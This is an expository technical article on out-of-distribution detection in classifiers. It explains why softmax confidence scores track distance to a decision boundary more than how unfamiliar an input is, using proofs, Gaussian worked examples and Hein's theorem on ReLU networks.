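# Aleatoric uncertainty and out-of-distribution detection: why softmax scores measure closeness to a decision boundary, and how far the objection holds

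## Classifier uncertainty and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing when a machine-learning model in use receives an input unlike the data it learned from. Much of the research concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. A classifier already assigns a probability to each class, so the simplest detector reuses those probabilities and treats an input as unfamiliar when the highest one is low. Critics have long objected that these probabilities express a different kind of uncertainty from the one needed to detect unfamiliar inputs.

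A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs has one output for each, and the two must sum to one. If it is given a photograph of an airplane, it still has to split the total between cat and dog, perhaps 50/50 or perhaps 90/10, and no training example bears directly on the split. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* and point out that the classifier may well give a confident answer if the picture happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs. Such a classifier rests on the premise that no class exists outside its list, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls the closed-set assumption in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes.

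### Unfamiliar inputs and the scores that flag them

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. For the cat-or-dog classifier, a new photograph of a dog is ID and the airplane is OOD.

A semantic shift introduces inputs from classes that the training set left out, so every answer the classifier can give is wrong. A covariate shift changes how the inputs look but leaves their labels valid, as when cartoons replace photographs or typed characters replace handwritten ones. Whether a detector should flag a cartoon dog depends on what the operator wants from the system. Researchers also grade semantic shifts by their distance from the training classes. For the cat-or-dog classifier, a fox would be near OOD because it resembles those classes, and the airplane is far OOD.

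OOD status differs slightly from outlyingness, which is how atypical an input is under the distribution of training inputs $p(x)$, whatever its label. As Li and colleagues note, an input can come from a low-density region of the training distribution without any distribution shift. For example, a photograph of a rare breed of dog taken from below is outlying but still ID.

Most detectors compute a score from the input and the model, then compare it with a threshold to decide whether the input is out-of-distribution. Researchers disagree about which score to use.

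The scores at issue here come from the classifier's final step. The last hidden layer of the network turns an image into a list of activations, and the space in which those lists live is the feature space. From the activations the network computes one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

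If the classifier gives the airplane a logit of 2 for cat and 0 for dog, the softmax output is 88% cat and 12% dog. Equal logits would give 50% each. The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the two most probable classes tie.

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is simply the probability of the predicted class, here 0.88, and a low value counts as a sign of an OOD input. Softmax entropy uses the whole list of probabilities:

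$$H = -\sum_k p(y=k \mid x)\,\log p(y=k \mid x)$$

Softmax entropy, measured in bits, is zero when one class has all the probability. With two classes, it reaches its maximum of 1 at a 50/50 split, and an 88/12 split has an entropy of about 0.53 bits. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) and softmax entropy rank inputs identically when there are only two classes. With more classes the rankings can differ, because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the losing classes.

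### Measuring a detector

One of the two metrics that recur throughout this literature is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random OOD input scores as more OOD than a random ID input. For example, suppose the ID inputs are four photographs of cats and dogs with MSPs of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.65, and the OOD inputs are three photographs of airplanes with MSPs of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60. The airplane has the lower MSP in nine of the twelve possible ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 75%. Random guessing would get 50% on average, and a perfect detector would get 100%.

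AUROC needs no threshold, but anyone who deploys a detector has to choose one. FPR@95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. If a test set has 100 ID photographs of cats and dogs and 40 OOD photographs of airplanes, the operator lowers the MSP threshold until 95 of the ID photographs pass. If 12 of the airplanes also pass, FPR@95 is 12/40, or 30%.

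Even a small group of ambiguous ID inputs can make the two metrics give very different results. Suppose 94 of the 100 photographs have higher MSPs than every airplane, and the other six are so blurred that their MSPs fall below every airplane's. The AUROC is 94%, which looks excellent. But accepting 95 photographs requires a threshold low enough to admit one of the blurred ones, and that threshold also admits every airplane, so FPR@95 is 100%.

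(Some authors swap the roles. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, fix the threshold at which the detector catches 95% of OOD pixels and count the ID pixels that it wrongly flags. Figures under the two conventions are not comparable.)

### The softmax baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced MSP as a detection score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They offered it as a simple baseline and said they hoped later work would surpass it. Their paper also gave the field its name, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). It gave researchers an easy way to run experiments, too, which was to train a classifier on one existing dataset and take OOD inputs from another.

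They showed that the softmax probability can be misleading as a measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the average probability of the predicted class was 91%, which at face value would mean that the noise was almost certainly a digit. Yet MSP separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits tended to get even higher probabilities. A detector needs only the ranking of the inputs, so MSP was informative even though the probabilities themselves were misleading.

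Results varied with the data. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color images in ten classes, MSP detected photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. For the digit classifier, it detected images of typeface letters with an AUROC of 85%. The weakest result was for a network that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text, where MSP separated newspaper words from weblog words with an AUROC of only 61%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed this to the similarity between weblog prose and newswire. They also tried a score similar to entropy, the divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution, and its results closely matched those of MSP.

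### Two kinds of uncertainty

The objection to softmax scores starts from a distinction older than deep learning. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about the label that more data cannot remove, because the classes overlap or the labels are noisy. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, give the example of a model that learns to predict coin flips. Its best possible output is 50/50, however many flips it has seen.

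Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data about which model is right, and more data would reduce it. Valdenegro-Toro describes a training set with one cat and a hundred dogs. A classifier trained on it fails on many cats, and adding cat photographs fixes this. More photographs would not remove aleatoric uncertainty, such as whether a dark smudge on a sofa is a cat or a dog.

A single output of 50/50 does not show which kind of uncertainty is present. To distinguish the kinds, researchers compare several models that all fit the training data. In Bayesian terms, the training data $\mathcal{D}$ give a distribution $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$ over the network's parameters $\theta$, broad where the data are few and narrow where they are plentiful. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate it with samples. A deep ensemble consists of several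 networks trained on the same data from different random starts. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) describes a method that needs less computation. It runs one network many times on the same input, switching off randomly chosen units on each run.

With a set of models in hand, the total uncertainty splits in two:

$$\underbrace{H[\,p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})\,]}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})}\, H[\,p(y \mid x, \theta)\,]}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{I(y; \theta \mid x, \mathcal{D})}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

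Predictive entropy is the entropy of the models' averaged class probabilities, and it represents total uncertainty. Average entropy is the mean of the models' individual entropies. It represents the aleatoric part, since it is high when the individual models each give spread-out predictions. Mutual information (MI) is predictive entropy minus average entropy, and it measures how much the models disagree. Smith and Gal describe it as the information about the model's parameters gained by learning the true label of $x$. If the data already constrain the parameters well at that input, the label adds little information.

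An ensemble of two models shows how the terms behave. The probabilities are invented, and the entropies are in bits.

| Input | Model A (cat / dog) | Model B (cat / dog) | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Dark smudge on a sofa | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
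| Airplane on which the models disagree | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Predictive entropy is the same for the smudge and the airplane, but mutual information separates them completely. The example assumes that the two models disagree about the airplane, which the formula does not guarantee. None of the three terms can be negative, so mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy. When the averaged prediction is confident, predictive entropy is low, and mutual information must be low too.

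According to *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023), Houlsby and colleagues introduced both this decomposition and the use of mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty. This is the most common formalism in the field, though some dispute it. For instance, *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that mutual information measures conflict between models more than it measures ignorance.

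### The conventional argument

With these terms in place, the case against softmax scores takes five steps.

1. A trained softmax classifier estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input. Training minimizes a loss whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.
2. The uncertainty in its output is therefore aleatoric. Even a perfect estimate of $p(y \mid x)$ stays spread out wherever the same input can carry different labels, and a single network has no further output that records how well the data support the estimate.
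3. Aleatoric uncertainty is high where classes compete, not where data are absent. A picture halfway between cat and dog keeps its high entropy however many such pictures the training set contains.
4. Epistemic uncertainty grows where data are absent. Models that fit the same training set have to agree near the training examples and are free to differ far away from them.
5. Epistemic scores, such as mutual information, should therefore detect OOD inputs better than MSP or softmax entropy does.

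The steps accumulated over several papers. A year before MSP appeared as a detection score, Gal and Ghahramani complained that users often misread softmax output as model confidence. In their example, a problem has two classes and one input variable, with training data only in a middle band. The fitted function keeps rising outside the band, and at a point far from any data the softmax assigns probability 1 to one class. Passing a range of plausible functions through the softmax instead gives a result that reflects how little the data determine at that point. This contrast is the intuition behind step 4.

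Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, observed that a prediction can have high entropy for two unrelated reasons: the input is in-distribution and lies where classes overlap, or it is out-of-distribution and lies far from the training data. Entropy alone cannot distinguish these cases, even when it is computed from an ensemble's averaged prediction, so they held that one must measure the spread of the ensemble, for example through mutual information. In their account, a Bayesian method aims to produce an ensemble whose members agree near the training data and disagree more the further an input lies from it. They called class overlap a "known-unknown", because a model can confidently identify such an input as hard to classify, and unfamiliarity with the test data an "unknown-unknown". Bayesian treatments count a mismatch between training and test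 data as part of model (epistemic) uncertainty, but Malinin and Gales made it a third kind of uncertainty, distributional uncertainty, which they trained a network to output directly.

Smith and Gal approached the question by studying adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. They hypothesized that such images lie away from the region that natural images occupy, which makes detecting them much like detecting OOD inputs. They expected both predictive entropy and mutual information to rise there. But predictive entropy also rises for an ordinary handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. A detector that thresholds entropy would flag this harmless image, whereas its mutual information stays low.

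Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues (2018) raised the same concern in *Discriminative Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, which deals with road scenes in which a network assigns a class to each pixel. Pixels on the border between two objects get uncertain predictions even when both objects are familiar, and the researchers attributed many of the false alarms from entropy-based detectors to these pixels.

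Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) made perhaps the sharpest version of this argument in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They call the average-entropy term aleatoric only for ID inputs. Aleatoric uncertainty describes which labels an observer would see at $x$, and if inputs like $x$ never occur, then $p(x) = 0$ and the conditional probability $p(y \mid x) = p(x, y)/p(x)$ is undefined. On their account, the softmax entropy of an OOD input is more or less arbitrary, and networks trained on the same data can give the same input anything from low to high entropy. They used softmax entropy to measure ambiguity among ID inputs and a separate score to measure unfamiliarity. Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, similarly divided the inputs that uncertainty methods flag, separating those near a decision boundary from those unlike anything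 in the training set.

By 2021 the preference for epistemic scores was standard enough that Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, could describe it as the typical Bayesian approach and list five papers that explicitly reject the aleatoric kind, among them that of Malinin and Gales. (Wang and Aitchison themselves defend a role for it.)

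Valdenegro-Toro teaches undergraduates that OOD detection "requires accurate epistemic uncertainty", on the ground that a model cannot predict correctly outside its training set. A figure in the course notes shows two overlapping clouds of training points, with data uncertainty where the clouds overlap and high model uncertainty wherever there are no points. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) likewise expects higher epistemic uncertainty on OOD inputs because the model was not trained on their domain. Li and colleagues disagree with this framing and hold that detectors of both kinds are designed to answer the wrong question.

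In *probly*, a paper presenting a software package for uncertainty estimation, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) call an input from a never-seen distribution "the prototypical case of ignorance". They add that researchers now use OOD detection mostly as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. Researchers who do this reverse the argument. They assume step 5 and rate an epistemic measure lower when it fails to separate OOD inputs from ID ones.

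## Why class probabilities track distance to the decision boundary

The objection to softmax scores applies even to a perfect classifier, one whose output equals the true $p(y \mid x)$ at every input, so it does not depend on any defect of neural networks. Li and colleagues call the uncertainty such a classifier expresses label uncertainty, and distinguish it from OOD uncertainty, which is about whether the input comes from the training distribution. A few lines of algebra show that even exact class probabilities do not determine how outlying an input is.

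### The reweighting proof

Let $p(x,y)$ be the joint density of inputs and labels. Take any positive function $g(x)$ that depends on the input alone, multiply the joint density by it, and rescale so that the total is one again:

$$\tilde p(x,y) = \frac{g(x)\,p(x,y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int g(x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

(The integral $Z$ has to be finite.) Summing over the labels gives the new density of inputs, and dividing by that density gives the new class probabilities:

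$$\tilde p(x) = \frac{g(x)\,p(x)}{Z}, \qquad \tilde p(y \mid x) = \frac{g(x)\,p(x,y)/Z}{g(x)\,p(x)/Z} = p(y \mid x)$$

The function $g$ cancels, so the class probabilities at every input stay the same. But setting $g(x) = q(x)/p(x)$ changes the input density to $q(x)$, which can be any density that is positive in the same places as $p(x)$.

Suppose someone has a large collection of cat and dog photographs and throws away 99% of those taken in snow, whatever the animal. Snowy photographs go from common to rare. But if 70% of them showed dogs before, about 70% still do, and the ideal classifier for the smaller collection gives a snowy photograph the same output as the ideal classifier for the full one.

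MSP, softmax entropy and every other function of the true class probabilities therefore have the same value at $x$ under both distributions, even though $x$ may be typical under one and extremely atypical under the other, so these probabilities alone cannot determine how atypical $x$ is.

Despite the proof, softmax scores may still help detect out-of-distribution inputs, for two reasons. The proof shows only that no rule works for every dataset, so ambiguity and outlyingness may still be correlated in a particular one. A trained network also only approximates the true probabilities, and its errors can depend on where its training data lay.

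### Two Gaussian classes

An example in two dimensions shows what this looks like in numbers. Two classes, left and right, are equally likely. Each produces points $(x_1, x_2)$ from a Gaussian with unit variance in both coordinates, centered at $(-2,0)$ for the left class and $(2,0)$ for the right. The log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities, are

$$\log \frac{p(\text{right} \mid x)}{p(\text{left} \mid x)} = \frac{(x_1+2)^2 - (x_1-2)^2}{2} = 4x_1$$

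The terms in $x_2$ are the same for both classes and drop out. The decision boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = 0$, and the predicted class has probability $1/(1+e^{-4|x_1|})$. The density does depend on $x_2$:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{4\pi}\left[e^{-\left((x_1+2)^2 + x_2^2\right)/2} + e^{-\left((x_1-2)^2 + x_2^2\right)/2}\right]$$

| Point | Position | Probability of predicted class | Entropy (bits) | Density |
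|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Midway between the classes | 0.5 | 1 | 0.022 |
| (2, 0) | Center of the right class | 0.9997 | 0.0044 | 0.080 |
| (2, 10) | Far above that center | 0.9997 | 0.0044 | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| (10, 0) | Far to the right of it | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| (0, 10) | On the boundary, far above the data | 0.5 | 1 | 4.2 × 10⁻²⁴ |

The points (2, 0) and (2, 10) get identical confidence, yet their densities differ by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about 5 × 10²¹. The most confident prediction in the table is at (10, 0), eight standard deviations from the nearest class center. Confidence can grow in a similar way in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. The prediction at (0, 0) has the maximum possible entropy, but the point is a fairly ordinary place for data. Its density is 27% of the density at a class center, and about a quarter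 of the data lies at points with lower density.

Now turn MSP into a detector whose threshold accepts 95% of ID data. It has to flag the 5% of points closest to the boundary, so the half-width $a$ of the flagged strip solves

$$\Phi(a-2) - \Phi(-a-2) = 0.05$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The solution is $a \approx 0.425$, which corresponds to an MSP threshold of about 0.85. The detector flags a vertical strip less than one unit wide that runs up and down the plane forever, and it accepts everything on either side.

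How well this works depends entirely on where the OOD inputs fall. Suppose they form a unit-variance Gaussian cloud of their own:

- Centered at (0, 10), the cloud straddles the boundary. The AUROC of MSP is about 86%, although FPR@95 is still 67%.
- Centered at (2, 10), it has the same horizontal spread as the right class, so the AUROC is exactly 50% and FPR@95 is 95%.
- Centered at (10, 0), nearly every OOD point gets higher confidence than nearly every ID point. The AUROC is practically zero.

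The true density separates all three clouds from the ID data almost perfectly. If OOD points are instead spread uniformly over the square from −10 to 10 in both coordinates, the strip covers just over 4% of them, so the MSP detector flags this noise slightly less often than it flags ID data. A density detector that also accepts 95% of ID data flags roughly 91% of the noise.

### Density as a yardstick

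Density is the natural measure of outlyingness here, but it also has faults. The odds that an input is OOD are proportional to $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, and Li and colleagues point out that this ratio cannot in general be inferred from the denominator alone. In their one-dimensional example, the ID data come from a standard Gaussian centered at 0 and the OOD data from one centered at 2. A detector that thresholds the true ID density flags values far from 0 on either side and reaches an AUROC of about 86%. Flagging only high values would give 92%. Li and colleagues note that a Gaussian model of the ID data approaches this optimum as its mean goes to minus infinity, even though its fit to the data becomes infinitely bad.

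Density also depends on the choice of coordinates. If a brightness reading $b$ is uniform between 0 and 1, every value is equally dense. If we record $u = b^2$ instead, the density becomes $1/(2\sqrt{u})$, so the darkest images count as the most typical. The class probabilities, like the ratio above, are the same in either coordinate. Density's faults matter most for inputs close to the training data, or when the detector's designer knows something about the OOD inputs. They do little to justify a score that gives (2, 0) and (2, 10) the same value.

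### The valid OOD region

The strip in the example is a special case of a more general construction. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, defined the valid OOD region of a score as the part of feature space where an OOD input would count as more uncertain than a chosen share of the training data. For an uncertainty score $U$ and features $z$, the region is

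$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, z' : P_{z \sim \text{train}}\left[\,U(z') > U(z)\,\right] > 1 - \epsilon \,\}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the detector flags OOD inputs that fall in the region, because they score as more uncertain than 95% of the training data, and misses all others.

For two classes whose weight vectors point in opposite directions, Pearce and colleagues proved that the region where MSP and softmax entropy flag inputs as OOD lies between two planes parallel to the decision boundary. With more classes, the region follows each boundary as a strip, which curves and widens where boundaries meet. A softmax score therefore flags an OOD input only if it lies closer to a boundary than most training data does, whereas a density score with Gaussian clusters flags any input outside a set of ellipsoids around the clusters.

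They also worked out that, with two classes, softmax uncertainty always rises fastest straight toward the boundary and doesn't change parallel to it. The uncertainty of a density score rises fastest away from the cluster centers.

According to Pearce and colleagues, a density detector will usually flag an input that softmax flags, but not the reverse. This holds less often when the classes overlap more. In the two-Gaussian example, a density detector that accepts 95% of ID data has a threshold of about 0.004, so it accepts (0, 0), where the density is 0.022, but MSP flags that point. Such cases are rare in their experiments, which used standard image datasets with little label ambiguity. They list class overlap as one reason softmax scores fail, because ambiguous training data legitimately occupies the low-confidence region and leaves less of it for detecting OOD inputs.

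Engineers working on classifiers with a reject option, the ability to decline to answer, had separate rules for the two situations long before deep learning. Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999), in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, set them out side by side. Ambiguity rejection, which they credit to Chow, declines to answer when

$$\max_j P(\omega_j \mid x) \le 1 - C_r$$

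where $\omega_j$ are the classes and $C_r$ is the cost of rejecting. This is an MSP threshold. Distance rejection declines when the overall density $f(x)$ falls below a threshold $C_D$. Boatas and colleagues state plainly that the ambiguity rule does not detect unknown classes.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call the second kind novelty rejection. They define ambiguity a little more widely than class overlap, to include places where the model is too simple to match the true relationship, such as a straight boundary fitted to classes that a curve divides. They note that a novelty rejector can filter inputs before they reach the classifier, because it only has to compare them with the training set, whereas an ambiguity rejector needs the classifier's output. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, which studies neural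 networks that monitor oil flow in pipelines, also describes a way to measure how novel an input is and relates the result to the reliability of the network's output. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that ambiguity rejection commonly means that an input falls close to the decision boundary, and novelty rejection that it falls where there was little or no training data.

### Log-odds and Euclidean distance

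"Distance to the decision boundary" is a loose description of what a softmax score measures. The softmax output depends on differences between logits, and the difference between two logits is the log-odds between those two classes. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, give the conversion into Euclidean distance in feature space. If the network predicts class $a$, and its last layer has weights $w$ and biases $b$, the distance from features $z$ to the plane where $a$ and $c$ tie is

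$$D(z, c) = \frac{\left|(w_a - w_c)^{\top} z + (b_a - b_c)\right|}{\lVert w_a - w_c \rVert}$$

The numerator is the logit gap. The formula gives the exact distance to the nearest boundary, but only a lower bound for other classes, because the nearest point on the plane may lie in a third class's region.

With two classes the denominator is constant, so log-odds and distance rank inputs identically. In the Gaussian example it equals 4, which is why the log-odds are $4x_1$. With more classes the denominator varies between pairs of classes, and the two rankings can differ. Suppose the difference between the weight vectors has length 4 for cat and dog, and length 1 for cat and fox. An image with a logit gap of 4 between cat and dog lies 1 unit from that boundary, and its MSP is about 98% if the remaining classes are negligible. An image with a gap of 2 between cat and fox has a lower MSP, 88%,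 even though it lies farther from its nearest boundary, at 2 units.

MSP also depends on how many other classes have logits close to the top one. If a ten-class network gives its top class a logit of 2 and every other class a logit of 0, the MSP is 45%. If only one other class has a logit of 0 and the remaining eight are far lower, the MSP is 88%, even though the gap between the top two logits is still 2.

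This distance is measured in feature space, not between images. The boundary is flat there, but the earlier layers can bend it into almost any shape in pixel space, so a visually trivial change to an image may move the image across the boundary.

Measurements on trained networks show that OOD inputs lie nearer the boundary on average. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (2024) reports distances for a small network trained on MNIST digits. The digits lay 5.86 units from the boundary on average, with a standard deviation of 0.62, and pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST lay 1.1 units closer. Liu and Qin found the same tendency for a CIFAR-10 classifier shown photographs of house numbers. They attribute it to classifiers tending to be more decisive about familiar inputs.

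As the Gaussian example would predict, Liu and Qin also found that the average distance to the boundaries grew as features moved away from the mean of the training features, for ID and OOD inputs alike. An OOD input far from the mean could therefore be as far from the boundaries as an ID input closer to the mean. They corrected for this by dividing each boundary distance by the input's distance from the training mean, then averaging over the classes. On CIFAR-10 with four OOD datasets, the corrected score had an average FPR@95 of 31%, compared with 61% for MSP, and an average AUROC of 94%, compared with 90%. Distance to the boundary was thus informative on these benchmarks, but it worked better when combined with distance from the training mean.

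### How the separation of the classes changes the result

The classes in the two-Gaussian example overlap slightly, with about 2% of points on the wrong side of the boundary. Moving the classes closer together or farther apart changes how informative a low MSP is about whether a point is an outlier.

| Class centers | Density at (0, 0), relative to a class center | Half-width of the flagged strip | MSP threshold |
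|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) and (1, 0) | 107% | 0.103 | 0.55 |
| (−2, 0) and (2, 0) | 27% | 0.425 | 0.85 |
| (−5, 0) and (5, 0) | 0.0007% | 3.355 | 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

With centers at −1 and 1, the two clouds merge into one, and its densest point lies on the decision boundary. The most typical inputs are then also the most ambiguous, so an MSP detector flags them first.

With centers at −5 and 5, almost no data lies near the boundary. The log-odds are now $10x_1$, so a point with an MSP below 99% lies within 0.46 of the boundary, where the density is at most 1/30,000 of its value at a class center. Points close to the boundary are therefore atypical here, and a very low MSP is good evidence that an input is unfamiliar.

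The converse still fails, because the points (5, 0) and (5, 10) have the same MSP while their densities again differ by a factor of $e^{50}$. Even among ID data, the score identifies outlying points only on the side of each cluster that faces the boundary. The detector flags the point (3, 0), which lies two standard deviations from the right-hand center on that side. It accepts the point (7, 0) with near-total confidence, although that point lies equally far out on the other side and has essentially the same density.

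In practice, single-precision arithmetic also rounds the threshold in the last row to exactly 1, because the two differ by only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Pearce and colleagues call this saturation. Once the scores of both ID and OOD inputs round to 1, the detector cannot rank them, although dividing the logits by ten before computing the entropy restores the order.

The catalytic converters that Boatas and colleagues studied are a real example of this geometry. They had sensor data for a fresh catalyst and for a "bad" one aged to the legal emission limit, and the two clusters were well separated in a four-feature space. Catalysts of intermediate age, for which they had no training data, would fall between the clusters. Catalysts worn past the limit would fall beyond the "bad" cluster, on the side away from the boundary. A threshold on class probability could catch some of the intermediate catalysts,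 but it would miss the severely worn ones, which would be classified as "bad" with high confidence. Boatas and colleagues therefore added a density threshold and marked out separate rejection areas on either side of the "bad" cluster, so that the monitor could distinguish intermediate catalysts from severely worn ones.

### Inputs outside the support of the training data

A Gaussian density is never exactly zero, so the true class probability at (2, 10) in the example is defined, even though a billion billion draws would almost certainly include no point that high. Real data distributions may have zero density in most of the space of possible images. If the process that generates the example discarded every point more than five units from the horizontal axis, $p(x)$ would be 0 at (2, 10) and the class probability there would be 0/0, which is undefined. This is why Mukhoti and colleagues reserve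 the term aleatoric for ID inputs.

The training objective shows what a network does there instead. The expected cross-entropy loss of a classifier with output $q(y \mid x)$ is

$$L(q) = -\int p(x) \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log q(y \mid x)\, dx$$

Regions where $p(x) = 0$ add nothing to this integral, whatever the classifier outputs there. One classifier might follow the $4x_1$ rule across the whole plane, and another might follow it inside the band and output 50/50 everywhere outside. Both achieve the lowest possible loss, and more training data from the same distribution would not favor either. A real network's output at (2, 10) is an extrapolation that depends on the architecture, the random initialization and the training procedure.

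Mukhoti and colleagues illustrate this with five networks trained on one-dimensional data that has a gap in the middle. Softmax entropy was reliably high where the training classes overlapped, between 3.5 and 4.5 units from zero on either side. Inside the gap, between −2 and 2, it could be low or high. This toy problem shows that networks can extrapolate arbitrarily, but it can't be used to estimate how often image classifiers do so.

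Under covariate shift, aleatoric uncertainty can still be meaningful outside the training data. A cartoon dog is still a dog, so a wider distribution that includes cartoons has a well-defined $p(y \mid x)$ for it. The aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful relative to that wider distribution, although the photographs in the training set do not determine its value. This does not extend to semantic shift. Annotators forced to call an airplane a cat or a dog would give each answer with some frequency, but that frequency would only describe how the annotators respond to the forced choice.

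The conventional argument, which treats all softmax entropy as aleatoric, therefore applies only to OOD inputs with low but positive density. Where the density is zero, theory alone does not determine whether the network's entropy will be high or low. A network might learn a tendency to extrapolate toward high entropy on unfamiliar inputs, and Pearce and colleagues attribute part of the success of softmax scores to such tendencies.

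## Why confidence grows far from the training data

The training loss does not determine a classifier's output where there is no data, but the architecture still constrains it. ReLU networks extrapolate linearly. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this makes the softmax output approach complete certainty in almost every direction as inputs move away from the data. The two-Gaussian example behaved this way to the left and right, because its log-odds of $4x_1$ grow without limit in magnitude.

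### A ReLU network is linear in pieces

A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. Suppose we know which units are on for some input. The units that are on pass their sums along unchanged and the others contribute nothing, so the network reduces to a chain of matrix multiplications and additions. The chain collapses into a single affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant:

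$$z(x) = Vx + a$$

Here $z(x)$ is the list of logits, and $V$ has one row per class and one column per input feature.

$V$ and $a$ change only when some unit switches on or off. The inputs that share an on/off pattern form a convex polytope, possibly unbounded, because they are the intersection of one half-space per hidden unit. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so it cuts the input space into finitely many polytopes. Convolutions, residual connections, average pooling and max pooling preserve this structure.

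A tiny network with two input features and three hidden units shows the pieces:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 4)$$

$$z_{\text{cat}} = 2h_1, \qquad z_{\text{dog}} = h_2 + h_3$$

The lines $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 = 4$ cut the plane into a triangle and six unbounded regions. Inside the triangle, the logits are $2x_1$ for cat and $x_2$ for dog. $h_3$ switches on across the triangle's slanted side, and the dog logit becomes $x_1 + 2x_2 - 4$.

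### Hein's theorem

Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves it along a ray away from the origin. The ray eventually enters one polytope and stays there, because there are only finitely many polytopes and the ray cannot return to one it has left. If it did return, convexity would put the whole stretch in between inside that polytope too, so the ray would never have left.

In the final polytope, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $j$ is

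$$z_k(\alpha x) - z_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)^{\top} x + (a_k - a_j)$$

where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. The constant term soon stops mattering. The class whose row has the largest product with $x$ pulls ahead of every other class at a steady rate, and its softmax probability is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-(z_k - z_j)}}$$

As the gaps grow, every exponential in the sum goes to zero and the probability goes to 1. By the theorem, if $V$ has no two identical rows in any polytope, then for almost any $x$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, some $\alpha$ gives one class a probability of at least $1 - \epsilon$.

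In the tiny network, the ray through (1, 1) gives the following values.

| Factor α | Input | Cat logit | Dog logit | Predicted class | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | Cat | 73% |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | Cat | 88% |
| 4 | (4, 4) | 8 | 8 | Tie | 50% |
| 6 | (6, 6) | 12 | 14 | Dog | 88% |
| 10 | (10, 10) | 20 | 26 | Dog | 99.8% |
| 20 | (20, 20) | 40 | 56 | Dog | 1 − 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

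The ray enters its final polytope at $\alpha = 2$. Confidence falls at first, because the logit for dog starts below that of the leading class. Once dog has the largest logit, confidence rises and approaches 1, even though the network predicted a different class at the start of the ray.

The same network violates the theorem's condition where both features are negative. All three hidden units are off there, so $V$ contains only zeros and the output stays at 50/50 no matter how far out the input is. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, and where they do occur, the theorem fails only for inputs in that region. The word "almost" is needed because of rays that run parallel to a decision boundary. Along the ray through (2, 1), both logits eventually grow at the same rate, so the gap stays at 4 and the MSP settles at 98%.

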